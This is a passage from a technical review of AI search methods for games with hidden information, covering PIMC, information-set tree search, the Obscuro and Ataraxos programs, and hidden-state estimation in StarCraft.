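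Each version played 1,500 games against the same set of opponents. The gain was larger in Dark Hex, which Li and colleagues attribute to its bigger board and longer list of possibilities. Programs that trained with ten candidates per move did worse than those that trained with 30 or more. Changing the number of candidates after training made little difference.

The program searches the five closest boards rather than a random sample from a belief. Suppose each of those five has a 12% chance of being the true board, and each of eight other candidates has a 5% chance. The program would search none of the eight, although the true board is among them 40% of the time. An autoregressive model would generate one of the eight in about 40% of its samples.

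Training the two networks together keeps the scores matched to the way the program currently plays. In Dark Hex, Li and colleagues compared the scoring network from halfway through training with the final one. Each network placed the true boards closest to the observations in games from its own stage of training. Neither did well on games from the start of training, before the program had learned to play.

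## How is a move chosen from a sample of hidden states?

The simplest way to choose a move from a set of guesses is *determinization*. The program treats each guess as the truth, analyses it as if both players could see everything, and averages the results. Parker and colleagues' Kriegspiel programs used this method when they passed about 350 boards to GNU Chess.

*Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) describes Perfect Information Monte Carlo (PIMC), the standard way to choose a move from a sample of hidden states.

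1. Draw a hidden state that fits what the player has seen.
2. For each legal move, use an ordinary perfect-information search to find the result of good play by both sides.
3. Add that result to the move's total.
4. Repeat until time runs out, then play the move with the best average.

A designer can build such a program quickly from existing software for games like chess. But it has two faults that neither more guesses nor a more accurate belief can remove. Ian Frank and David Basin studied these faults in bridge in 1998 and named them *strategy fusion* and *non-locality*.

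### Strategy fusion

Suppose a prize worth 100 points is equally likely to be in the left or right box. You can stop now and take 70 points, or play on and then open one box.

| Plan | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Play on, then open the left box | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Play on, then open the right box | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Play on, then open the box with the prize | 100 | 100 | 100 |

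You cannot follow the last plan because you don't know where the prize is. PIMC still assigns playing on a value of 100 because it combines two plans, opening the left box in samples where the prize is on the left and the right box in samples where it is on the right. It therefore plays on, assigns each box a value of 50 at the next turn, and earns 20 points less on average than if it had stopped.

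The same mistake makes PIMC treat information as worthless. Suppose you could give up 10 points to look inside the boxes, which would guarantee you 90. PIMC would never look, because it wrongly expects 100 without looking. In bridge, a player who is missing a queen can often capture it from either opponent, but has to guess which one holds it. PIMC searches each sampled deal with every card visible, so it always guesses correctly in the search and overrates any line of play that puts off the guess.

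### Non-locality

Now suppose an opponent knows where the prize is and has to give you whatever you win. You must open one box. If the prize is on the left, the opponent can give you 10 points to end the game before you choose.

If the opponent never does this, each box has a 50% chance of holding the prize and is worth 50 points, so a program that averages scores them equally. But if you open the left box half the time, an opponent with the prize on the left expects to lose 50 points and will pay the 10 instead. You then get 10 points when the prize is on the left and an average of 50 when it is on the right, for an overall average of 30. If you open the left box no more than 10% of the time, the opponent gains nothing by paying, and you average 50.

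How often you should open the left box therefore depends on the 10-point payment, even though the opponent can no longer make it by the time you choose. PIMC considers only what can happen from the current position onwards, so it cannot take the payment into account. The modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game poses the same problem because its three choices also have equal values, but only one mixture of them is safe.

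### Why such a program never bluffs

Arjonilla and colleagues illustrate another consequence with a tiny version of Liar's Dice. Two players each secretly roll a two-sided die. The first player announces "I have a one" or "I have a two", and the second can call it a lie.

Suppose the program is the first player and rolled a one. Its die is a one in every hidden state that fits this roll, and the simulated opponent can see it. The opponent therefore catches every lie, so the program calculates that lying always loses. After enough games, a real opponent will notice that "I have a two" always means a two, and can infer the program's roll from its announcements.

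PIMC is still a leading method in bridge, skat and many other trick-taking games, according to Arjonilla and colleagues. If someone were going to open both boxes before you had to choose, playing on really would be worth 100 points. Trick-taking games are partly like this because each trick reveals more of the cards. The importance of hiding one's own hand also varies between games, and Arjonilla and colleagues suggest that it may matter less towards the end of a trick-taking game, when players focus on collecting points.

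### One tree for all the guesses

*Information-set Monte Carlo tree search* (IS-MCTS) avoids strategy fusion by building one tree for all the guesses. Each point in the tree where a player moves represents an information set rather than a single hidden state. The program repeatedly draws a guess at the hidden state and follows a path down the tree, favoring moves that have done well but giving a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. At the end of the path, it adds a new point, plays random moves until the game ends and records the result at every point it passed.

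In the box example, guesses that put the prize on the left and guesses that put it on the right now lead to the same point in the tree. The program averages all the results of opening the left box and, separately, all the results of opening the right box. Each average is about 50, so playing on is worth about 50, and the program correctly stops and takes 70.

Even with a shared tree, the program does not learn to bluff if every guess contains its real die. In Liar's Dice, the simulated opponent can no longer see that die. But when the real die is not a two, the opponent hears "I have a two" only in games where the claim is false, so it soon learns to challenge every time.

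Arjonilla and colleagues therefore sometimes draw guesses from what everyone knows, which allows either die for the first player. They use

mixed belief = (1 − *λ*) × private belief + *λ* × public belief,

where the private belief uses everything the player has seen and *λ* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the two combinations in which the first player has a one get 37.5% each, and the two in which that player has a two get 12.5% each. The simulated opponent now sometimes meets an honest "two", so challenging it has a cost and lying can succeed.

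The mixture improved both PIMC and IS-MCTS in tests on small card games, Liar's Dice and a simplified form of poker, and the best setting depended on the stage of the game. But a quarter of the guesses in this example give the player a die that the player knows is wrong. In a large game, the public belief also contains far more combinations than the private one. A program for such a game needs a way to include the possibilities that matter to the opponent without including everything that is publicly possible.

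### Which positions Obscuro keeps

Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, chooses these possibilities based on what the opponent might believe. It has time to analyse only a small part of its complete list of possible positions, so it starts with those from its previous search that are still possible. If there are fewer than 256, it adds random positions from the list until it has 256 or the list runs out.

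It then builds a subgame from the positions in its sample, along with positions from its previous search that the opponent would consider possible if one of the sampled positions were real. It drops any position that the opponent must have ruled out.

The earlier example with two knights and two pawns shows where this cuts off the chain of reasoning. Black cannot see one of the knights and must consider that White may have moved the pawn on the left edge instead. Obscuro, playing White, would keep that possibility. But if White had moved the edge pawn, White would have had to consider that a Black pawn might be on e5 instead of d5. Both players can rule this out in the real position, so Obscuro would drop it and everything further down the nine-step chain.

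Zhang and Sandholm call the method *knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving*. Their 2021 program used knowledge-limited subgame solving, which kept White's policy from the previous search fixed in the alternative with the edge pawn. Obscuro recalculates that policy together with the rest of the subgame. It also keeps such alternatives in its tree for longer, so it can find bluffs that take many moves to work.

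Obscuro made one of these bluffs in a game against itself. White could see the exact position and captured on d6 with a bishop, although Black defended that square. Black did not know where White's queen was. If it was on d1, the bishop was protected, and Black would lose its own queen by recapturing. PIMC would have rejected the capture because its simulated opponent would have seen that the bishop was unprotected.

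### Solving the subgame as it grows

Obscuro uses a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation to find an approximate equilibrium of the subgame. While one processor thread improves both players' policies, two others extend the tree. Obscuro evaluates each new position with Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, and its initial policy at a new information set is to play the move Stockfish rates highest.

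The program decides where to extend the tree by letting one player explore while the other follows the current policy, and it swaps the roles after each extension. The exploring player sometimes picks at random among moves that the current policy uses, and sometimes picks a move that looks promising or that the program has rarely examined. The program need not examine a position if neither player would choose a move leading to it, because that position cannot affect the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm prove that, with unlimited time, this method finds an equilibrium of the game being searched.

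With five seconds per move, the finished tree contained about 1.07 million positions on average and reached 10.7 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. About 181,000 of those positions came from the search on the previous turn.

Like the safe poker methods, Obscuro lets the simulated opponent leave the subgame and take a payoff instead. It bases these payoffs on values from its previous search. In a newly sampled position, it pessimistically assumes that the opponent can see the whole board.

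Obscuro also gives each of the opponent's information sets a weight in the calculation. This weight is the average of an equal share and the share implied by the opponent's policy in the previous search. With four information sets, an equal share is 25%, so a set with a probability of 70% in the previous search gets a weight of (70% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 47.5%. A set with a previous probability of zero still gets 12.5%, so it still counts in the calculation.

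If the opponent would do better by entering the subgame from some information set than by taking the payoff for staying out, Obscuro tries to reduce the difference. Once the opponent would take that payoff at every information set, Obscuro instead lets the opponent choose the information set that is worst for Obscuro and tries to do as well as possible there. It can switch back to the first objective if a later extension of the tree reveals a problem.

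### Limiting the randomness

Players of Fog of War chess need to randomise their moves. Otherwise, an opponent who knew their policy could predict every unseen move and would in effect be playing ordinary chess with a full view of the board. Obscuro varied its openings over 10,000 games against itself, starting with the queen's pawn 66% of the time and the c-file pawn beside it 30% of the time.

But the policy at the end of a search also gives some moves a positive probability only because the calculation has not settled. Obscuro therefore keeps the most likely move and at most two others, which must have had a positive probability throughout the second half of the search time. It transfers the probability of all the remaining moves to the most likely one.

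Suppose the search gives five moves probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the first three pass this test. Obscuro will play those three with probabilities of 65%, 20% and 15% if the solved policy is at least as good as the previous search indicated. Otherwise, it always plays the most likely move.

### Why Obscuro has no worst-case guarantee

The positions that Obscuro drops can affect which move is right. White's best move may depend on how Black would respond in another position, which may depend on what White would do in a position that the program has removed. In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm constructed a game in which searching with their earlier method made a policy easier to exploit than not searching at all. Obscuro's version has no worst-case guarantee either.

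Obscuro's developers give several arguments for searching without a guarantee. Traditional methods with a guarantee need the whole common-knowledge set, which can be far too large to list in Fog of War chess. Obscuro also has no blueprint for the full game, only the results of its previous search, so it has no complete policy that a new search could be guaranteed to match. Those results are often poor deep in the tree, where the program has looked only a few moves ahead, so a new search has plenty of room to improve them. The earlier method also reliably reduced exploitability in the small and medium-sized games on which they tested it.

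In 2023, Liu, Fu and colleagues developed a variant of the earlier method that has a safety guarantee and does not need the whole set. Zhang and Sandholm object that it keeps the new policy too close to the old one, which is a serious handicap when the old one is bad. It also removes the alternatives that only the opponent considers possible, so it would miss long bluffs. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), Sokota, Farina and colleagues call the variant promising for games with a lot of hidden information.

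Besides dropping positions, Obscuro also approximates when it evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree. It uses Stockfish, which evaluates them as if both players could see them, so a form of determinization remains there. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this causes problems in games with hidden information and suggest learning an evaluation designed for such games. The main evidence for Obscuro's approach is how well it plays.

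### Obscuro's matches

Obscuro scored 85.1% (834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses) against the previous best program, which Zhang and Sandholm had also built, in 2021. It then won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated between 1450 and 2006 on chess.com. Finally, it won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human, who was rated 2318, and lost the other four. Each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. The games took place over two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight.

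If the two had been equally strong, the chance of a result at least this one-sided in either direction would have been about 1.2%. The match is good evidence that Obscuro was stronger, but 20 games are too few to measure its lead precisely. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

Zhang and Sandholm also played Obscuro against versions of itself with one feature removed or weakened.

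| Change to the opposing version | Obscuro's score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evaluation based on material and visible squares, instead of Stockfish's | 81.9% | 1,000 |
| No limit on the number of moves it mixes, and no need for the policy to be safe | 70.2% | 1,000 |
| Its own policy fixed in positions that only the opponent considers possible | 58.0% | 1,000 |
| Both players explore when the tree grows | 53.3% | 10,000 |
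| Equal weights for the opponent's information sets | 53.3% | 10,000 |

The evaluation mattered most, but the version with the simple evaluation still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, so the improved search made up for its much weaker evaluation. The large effect of limiting randomness is more surprising, since equilibrium play needs some randomness. It suggests that much of the randomness in the unfinished solutions was error that hurt play.

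Extra time helped, but by less and less. Doubling the time from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second gave a score of 56.4% against the version with less time, while doubling it from eight to sixteen seconds gave 52.3%.

### How Ataraxos searches

Obscuro starts from a complete list of possible hidden states, which nobody can make for a full Stratego setup. Ataraxos instead gets its guesses from its belief network. It carries out four steps before each move.

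1. It draws about 1,000 ÷ *n* possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, where *n* is the number of legal moves.
2. It tries every legal move with every arrangement, which makes about 1,000 rollouts in all. Each lasts 40 moves, counting both players. The first is the move under test, and the move network chooses the other 39.
3. It uses the same network to predict the result from the final position of each rollout, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and averages the predictions for each legal move.
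4. It adjusts the network's move probabilities using these averages and draws its move from the new probabilities.

With 25 legal moves, for example, the program would draw 40 arrangements and test all 25 moves on each, so no move can score better just because it was tested on easier arrangements.

The guesses play the same part as in PIMC, but the simulated players in the rollouts do not see the guessed pieces. At every step, the network receives only what the player to move would know. In the example with the boxes, the player would have to open a box without knowing where the prize was, so the rollouts would value playing on at 50. A simulated opponent facing a bluff sees only an unidentified piece and reacts as the network learned to in training, so a bluff that would have succeeded in self-play can also succeed in a rollout.

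### One small change of policy

If Ataraxos always played the move with the best average, it would become predictable and would put too much trust in small differences between estimates. Instead, it chooses the policy *π* that maximises

Σ_a *π*(*a*) *q*(*a*) − *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) − *β* KL(*π*, *π*_net).

Here *q*(*a*) is the average value of move *a*, and *π*_net is the move network's policy. The reference policy *ρ*, called the *magnet*, picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

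KL(*π*, *ρ*) = Σ_a *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*)/*ρ*(*a*)).

It is zero when the two are identical. The first term in the objective rewards good moves, the second keeps the policy from losing all its randomness, and the third keeps it close to the network's own policy.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another must bring no gain. This requires *q*(*a*) + *α* ln *ρ*(*a*) + *β* ln *π*_net(*a*) − (*α* + *β*) ln *π*(*a*) to be the same for every move. Solving for *π*(*a*) gives the update,

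*π*(*a*) ∝ [e^*q*(*a*) × *ρ*(*a*)^*α* × *π*_net(*a*)^*β*]^(1/(*α* + *β*)).

Sokota and colleagues set *α* to 0.002 and *β* to 0.02, so the exponent is 1/0.022, or about 45. If one move has a value 0.01 higher than another, the update multiplies its weight relative to the other move's by e^(0.01/0.022), or about 1.58. On the scale from −1 to 1, an advantage of 0.01 equals only half a percentage point of winning probability, counting a draw as half a win.

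Suppose Ataraxos is choosing between two moves, A and B, which the magnet treats equally. The network gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, but the average rollout value is 0.10 for A and 0.11 for B. Raising the network's probabilities to the power 0.02/0.022 gives weights of 0.63 for A and 0.43 for B. B's 0.01 advantage in value multiplies its weight by 1.58, to 0.68, so Ataraxos plays B about 52% of the time. If the advantage were 0.10, it would play B more than 98% of the time.

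During training, the network also used a penalty for moving away from its previous policy, with a coefficient of 0.1. The search can use a weaker penalty because it has better value estimates and because a change at this decision does not affect the network's behaviour elsewhere. Sokota and colleagues could not remove the search's penalty entirely, because without it the program played much worse than with no search.

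### Why the search needs no common-knowledge set

Poker programs such as ReBeL plan for every hand either player might hold, because the right policy for one hand depends on the policies for the others. Ataraxos calculates a policy only for the pieces it actually has. *The Update-Equivalence Framework* explains why this can still make sense.

Some training methods repeatedly update a policy in every information set of a game. Each update needs only the current policy at that information set and the average value of each action there, assuming that everyone follows the current policy before and afterwards. If one round of these updates would improve the policy as a whole, a program can get the same benefit during play by calculating the update only for the information set it has reached and acting on it. This works because it would do the same in any other information set, such as one where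 it held different pieces.

Sokota, Farina and colleagues call a search *update-equivalent* to a training method if, from any starting policy and in any information set, it chooses actions with the same probabilities as the training method's next policy. The search needs hidden states drawn from the player's own belief and a way to simulate the rest of the game. As the number of rollouts grows, the estimated action values approach the true ones, and the search approaches the exact update. The search does not need to list the common-knowledge set, because the training update at one information set does not use the updates at the others.

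Under this argument, the guarantee is no stronger than the training method's own. The training method must also produce a good policy at its latest step. Ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation does not meet this requirement, because its proof covers only the average of all its policies.

For fully cooperative games, Sokota, Farina and colleagues prove that updating every information set at once with *mirror descent* cannot lower the team's expected score if every action starts with a positive probability and the step size *η* is small enough. Mirror descent multiplies each action's probability by e^(*ηq*(*a*)) and rescales the results to add up to one.

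In games between opponents, the same update can cycle. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if one player starts to favour Rock, the other has reason to favour Paper, which then makes Scissors attractive to the first. The magnet dampens these swings by pulling both players towards a fixed policy. Ataraxos uses this modified update, called *magnetic mirror descent*. In experiments it has reliably approached an equilibrium, but Sokota, Farina and colleagues present the improvement from search as conditional on this convergence, not as a proven result.

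### Tests in small games and Hanabi

They tested the cooperative version in two-player Hanabi against SPARTA and RLSearch, which retrains its policy during play. All the searches in the table below planned for both players and started from blueprints that scored about 24.2 out of 25.

| Search | Belief | Time per move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | Exact | 450 seconds | 24.61 |
| RLSearch | Exact | 180 seconds | 24.62 |
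| Mirror descent search | Learned | 2 seconds | 24.62 |

The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.03, so the scores are effectively equal. With seven cards per player, where a complete list of histories is too long to use, mirror descent search scored 24.28 in two seconds per move, and RLSearch scored 24.18 in 310 seconds.

The program missed chances to improve the blueprint if the step size was too small. But a step size that was too large changed how the players acted so much that the belief, which was calculated as if everyone had followed the blueprint, became misleading.

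The games between opponents were three-by-three Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. The search used a particle filter with only ten particles and started from a policy that moved at random. If the filter ran out of particles, the program played a random move.

Exploitability was estimated by training an opponent specifically to beat each program. On a scale from 0 to 100, search lowered the random policy's exploitability from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Policies trained for ten million steps with magnetic mirror descent, without search, reached 20 and 15. Search therefore improved the random policy considerably but left it much more exploitable than the trained policies.

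### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if draws count as half a win. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, the probability of Ataraxos doing at least this well would have been less than 0.03%.

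Niemeijer could learn from each game, so the games were not really independent. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and Sokota and colleagues spread the series over three weeks to give him time to prepare. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos later played 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship and won 38.

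The search averaged 1.26 seconds per move on one H100 graphics processor, less time than human players use. But Sokota and colleagues point out that extra time can bring only a limited gain, because the search imitates a single training update. In the example with moves A and B, more rollouts would give a better estimate of B's 0.01 advantage, but even with a perfect estimate, the program would play B only 52% of the time.

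After one round of training, both players would have new policies throughout the game, which would change the belief and the value of every move. Applying the formula again with the same values would therefore not be equivalent to a second round. In small games, Sokota, Farina and colleagues tried three ways to account for some of these changes: also updating the player's later decisions, also updating the opponent's next decision, or retraining the belief to follow the new policy. Each method converged when repeated many times, though they again had no proof.

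### A complete list or a trained network

Obscuro and Ataraxos both search from a limited number of hidden states without ever building the common-knowledge set, but their methods have different requirements.

| | Obscuro | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Source of hidden states | Random draws from a complete list of possible positions | Samples from a belief network |
| How it simulates later moves | Solves for both players' policies in a growing tree | Lets its move network play both sides |
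| How it evaluates final positions | Stockfish | Its own move network |
| Training | None of its own | A week on 16 H100s, then four days on 4 H100s for the belief |
| Use of extra time | A larger tree and a better solution | Better value estimates for a single update |

Obscuro can sample positions uniformly because its solver computes which ones the opponent would try to reach, so it never has to learn a belief from recorded games. But in Stratego, 256 random setups would miss nearly every setup an experienced player might choose. Zhang and Sandholm say that games with more hidden information may be beyond their current method, which also benefits from an existing strong engine for ordinary chess.

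Ataraxos can use a few dozen samples because its belief network concentrates on likely setups. But it depends on that network and on a move network that is already good. Its rollouts show how the game would continue if both players followed the move network's policy, whereas Obscuro's solver can find a reply that was not in either player's earlier policy.

Zhang and Sandholm suggest improving Obscuro by learning its evaluation and by drawing positions from a model of the opponent's behaviour, as Ataraxos does. Sokota and colleagues suggest adding ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving to Ataraxos, so that it could keep improving its policy for as long as it had time to search.

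## How is hidden state estimated in real-time strategy games?

In Stratego and Fog of War chess, each player starts with a known set of pieces and moves one per turn. In StarCraft and its sequel, both players keep adding units and buildings, and dozens of units on each side can move at once. A belief about the opponent therefore has to cover which units and buildings exist, where they are, and what the opponent is building.

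A player's observations also go out of date. On open ground, the area where a unit could be is four times as large 20 seconds after it leaves view as it is after ten seconds. Meanwhile, the opponent may have trained several more units.

Most research on this problem uses the original StarCraft, released in 1998. Its players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units. Researchers can run a *replay*, a recording of a finished game, through the game's software to recover everything each player could not see. This gives them the correct answers for training and testing.

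### One particle for each unit out of sight

In *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2011) explain why an ordinary particle filter is hard to use in StarCraft. An opponent may have several identical units, and a player who sees one can't tell which unit's particles to update.

Their program keeps only one particle for each enemy unit that has gone out of view, and it updates the particles in four steps.

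1. Move each particle along a fixed course, which combines the direction in which the unit was last moving with the direction of a nearby chokepoint, a narrow passage between two regions of the map.
2. Reduce the particle's weight, which starts at 1 and stands for the program's confidence in the guess.
3. Delete particles that have run out of weight or are now within view.
4. Add a particle for each enemy unit that has just left view.

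A particle's weight falls faster for units that move around more. In games between Protoss and Zerg, particles for flying attackers lasted about six seconds and those for ground attackers about 22 seconds. Particles for buildings and workers never lost weight.

To estimate the threat in a region, the program adds the weights of the particles there to the number of visible enemy units. Suppose it can see two enemy units in a region, and three ground attackers disappeared there 11 seconds ago. Each of the three now has a weight of about 0.5, so the estimated threat is 3.5. If all three are still there, the true number is five and the error is 1.5.

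Weber and colleagues added up such errors over all regions and chose the movement and decay settings that minimized the average error. They used ten expert replays for each pairing of races, with all unit positions recorded every five seconds. On their accuracy scale, 0 means ignoring units out of view and 1 means perfectly following every unit seen so far. Leaving each particle at its last known position scored 0.669, and the tuned model scored 0.739. They do not mention testing on separate replays, so part of the tuned model's lead may come from fitting those particular games. A model could also score 1 without knowing about units the player had never seen.

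They then added the model to EISBot, a program (or *bot*) that plays StarCraft. EISBot used the model to decide where to defend and attack. It played 36 games with each of four settings, against three competition bots and the game's built-in opponents.

| Information about enemy units out of view | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Last known positions | 67% |
| Tuned particles | 78% |
| True positions of all units | 67% |

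The tuned model's lead is four games, which could easily be chance. Weber and colleagues think the most likely reason the version with full information did poorly is that it had no need to scout, and scouts had been distracting the opponent from EISBot's attacks.

### A single complete guess

Weber and colleagues' weights help a bot judge threats, but a search needs a complete position to simulate play from. Methods that find many positions consistent with all observations, such as those of Parker and colleagues, can be too slow when a bot must make several decisions per second. In *Single believe state generation for partially observable real-time strategy games*, Uriarte and Ontañón (2017) therefore generated only one such position.

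One method starts with the units in view and adds every enemy unit seen earlier, at its last known position. If the player can now see that this position is empty, the method moves the unit to the nearest spot out of view. It also adds buildings the opponent must have. In StarCraft, for example, a Terran player needs a Barracks to train a Marine, so seeing a Marine implies a Barracks, which the method places at the hidden spot closest to the Marine.

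In μRTS, a simplified strategy game for research, a tree search using this guess performed only 8% to 15% worse than one with access to the whole map. The second paper, *Single Believe State Generation for Handling Partial Observability with MCTS in StarCraft* (2017), tested the method in a StarCraft bot called Nova. The search controlled only Nova's military units, which it grouped by type and region. It restarted about every 17 seconds and simulated up to two minutes of play.

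Nova played 100 games in each setting against the game's built-in opponent. When its search included only the enemy units in view, Nova lost most of its games. With the single guess, it lost none and drew only a few, and its win rate did not differ significantly from that of a version with access to the full game state. The draws came from games in which Nova could not find the last enemy units.

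Uriarte and Ontañón had reason to expect worse results. Determinization tends to work well when players discover hidden information quickly, but the two had found that uncertainty in μRTS hardly shrank and could even grow. For instance, a losing player has fewer and fewer units left to observe the map.

However, Nova won so many games in the StarCraft test with the single guess that a better belief had little room to improve its results. The method also works only on maps with two starting positions, where each player knows where the other begins. Because the search treats its guess as the true state, it assigns no value to scouting.

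The guess also leaves out anything the player has neither seen nor proved to exist. For example, seeing one Marine proves that the opponent has built a Barracks, but the guess omits the ten other Marines the Barracks may have trained since.

### Learning to predict unit counts

In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018), Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues trained a neural network, which they called a *defogger*, to estimate unseen forces from what human players usually build. Its training data came from about 65,000 StarCraft games between people.

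The network divides the map into a coarse grid and predicts how many units of each type are in each cell, both now and a short time ahead. An *encoder* compresses the visible map into a list of numbers, a recurrent network combines this list with information kept from earlier moments, and a *decoder* expands the result into a new map. Synnaeve and colleagues compared the network with simple rules, such as remembering every enemy unit seen so far. They scored separately whether it predicted the right types of unit and how far off its counts were.

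A strong rule-based bot's win rate rose from 61% to 66% when it used the defogger's predictions to choose what to build. It played worse when it used them for tactics.

*High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018) describes another use for the hidden information in replays. A bot learned when to switch strategies and was also trained to predict the full game state. It won substantially more games against strong community bots than the baseline version did. The prediction task shaped what the network learned, and the bot did not need to search from its predictions.

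*DefogGAN* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2020) aimed for more realistic maps. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The *generator* produces maps, and the *discriminator* learns to tell them from real ones. DefogGAN's generator receives the current view and a record of past sightings. It is trained mainly to match the true map and, to a much smaller degree, to fool the discriminator.

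Jeong and colleagues took their data from between the seventh and seventeenth minutes of more than 33,000 professional replays. They reduced each map from 4,096 × 4,096 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 cells. For each cell, the generator has to predict a count for each of 66 types of friendly and enemy unit, which makes 67,584 counts in total. On average, only about 141 of these are above zero.

| Method | Mean squared error in counts | Precision | Recall |
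|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering past sightings | 0.00370 | 0.937 | 0.777 |
| Encoder-decoder without a GAN | 0.00311 | 0.933 | 0.538 |
| DefogGAN | 0.00208 | 0.913 | 0.807 |

*Precision* is the share of predicted units that are actually there, counting each type once per cell. *Recall* is the share of units actually there that the method predicts, counted the same way. DefogGAN's squared error was 44% lower than memory's, so its counts were much closer to the true ones, but it was only slightly better at finding where units were. These figures imply that, in an average position, it found about four more of the 141 occupied entries than memory did, but also marked three or four more empty entries as occupied.

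Much of DefogGAN's lead over the older encoder-decoder may come from preserving what the player already knew. Copying the current view gives a recall of 0.579, and the older network scored lower, so it was missing some units that were visible. DefogGAN has a direct connection that carries its input to its output, and without that connection its recall fell to 0.437. Jeong and colleagues did not test DefogGAN in a program that plays the game.

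### Half an army in two places

A map of predicted counts can be accurate on average and still describe a position that could never occur. Suppose the opponent has ten tanks, which are equally likely to be all at the eastern base or all at the western one. If a network predicts *x* tanks in the east, its average squared error there is

½(10 − *x*)² + ½*x*² = 50 − 10*x* + *x*².

This is smallest at *x* = 5, and the same calculation applies to the west. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore predict five tanks at each base, although the true number is always ten or zero.

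Now suppose your army can beat five tanks but not ten. A search that starts from the predicted map will rate an attack on either base as safe, but half of such attacks will run into all ten tanks and fail. Simulating a battle from the average position generally doesn't give the average result over all possible positions.

To search, a program needs to draw complete positions, half with all ten tanks in the east and half with all ten in the west. It can then simulate an attack in each and find the true odds. If the simulated players don't know which position was drawn, as in Ataraxos, the search can also show that sending a scout first is worthwhile.

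Giving each base a 50% chance of holding the ten tanks is not enough, because sampling each base separately could produce 20 tanks or none. The same problem arises with the Flag and the two squares in Stratego. In principle, an autoregressive model could avoid it for units on a map too.

Predicted counts are still useful when only totals matter. The two predictions of five add up to the correct ten, which may be all a bot needs to decide how many anti-tank units to build. This may be why Synnaeve and colleagues' defogger helped with production but hurt tactics, since tactics depend on where a whole army is.

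A search can use Uriarte and Ontañón's single guess because it puts all ten tanks in one place, but the guess ignores the other base. DefogGAN does not solve the problem either, because it always produces the same map from the same observations. Many GANs can produce a different picture each time because they receive random numbers as input, but DefogGAN receives only the player's observations.

### Defoggers and world models for StarCraft II

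Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues, in *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, built a defogger for StarCraft II as part of British defence research on command and control (C2). They designed it to advise a human player, so they did not test it in a bot. They used 79,806 replays of games between Terran players, a 64 × 64 grid and 40 unit types.

The defogger's predictions of hidden enemy units were scored by *intersection over union*, which is the number of places where it correctly predicted units divided by the number where it predicted units or units were actually present. It scored 0.42, while the best simple baseline, which mirrored the player's own position, scored 0.26. Its lead was larger in finding places where the opponent was mining, with 0.72 against a baseline score of 0.19.

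Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues found that their network could locate bases and other fixed targets but had limited success with mobile forces. Its score for hidden units was above 60% early in the game and fell below 30% later. They also could not get the network to learn anything useful from earlier moments, although they had included a recurrent part for that purpose.

Another version predicted a mean and a variance for every count, to indicate how uncertain each prediction was. The variance tended to be higher where the errors were larger, but the score for hidden units dropped to 0.31. Even perfect variances would not allow a program to sample whole positions. In the example with the tanks, both bases would have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, but these numbers would not show that tanks at one base rule out tanks at the other.

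A defogger also leaves out the player's own next action. It estimates what will happen given the observations so far, but a search needs predictions for the different actions the player might take, such as attacking or building a factory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raise this objection to the 2018 defogger in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026). Their program, StarWM, is a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. It is an eight-billion-parameter language model retrained on about 50,000 examples from games between a scripted bot and the built-in opponent.

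StarWM receives a text description of the player's view and a planned action, and predicts what the player will see five seconds later. It does not reconstruct the rest of the map. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual positions of units, with a penalty for missing or invented ones. For the player's own side, StarWM reduced this error to 3.46, from 8.37 for a baseline that copied the current view. For the enemy's side, StarWM's error was 18.09, worse than the baseline's 16.13. Giving StarWM two earlier views helped only slightly.

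StarWM nevertheless improved play. A larger language model proposed an action, received StarWM's prediction and could then revise the action. Over 20 games at each of three difficulty levels, this raised the larger model's win rate against the built-in opponent from 20% to 50%, from 25% to 40% and from 20% to 50%. The gain is too large to be luck, but it probably did not come from better knowledge of the enemy, because the most visible improvements were in managing the player's own economy, such as building supply depots before a shortage stopped production. The game paused while the models worked. With a smaller language model choosing the actions, each decision took about 12 seconds.

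Zhang and colleagues leave belief modelling to future work, and other recent projects haven't filled this gap either. *Carefully Structured Compression* (2024), which presents a way to store StarCraft II data, includes a forecasting test, but the test is to predict where the player's own units will be. *RTSGameBench* (2026) comes closer. It tests models that take images and text, and one of its tasks is to destroy a target inside a fortified base that the model can't fully see. The model should work out what is defending the base and choose its army to match, but the score depends only on whether it destroys the target within ten minutes. A model that misjudges the defences can therefore still pass if its army is large enough.

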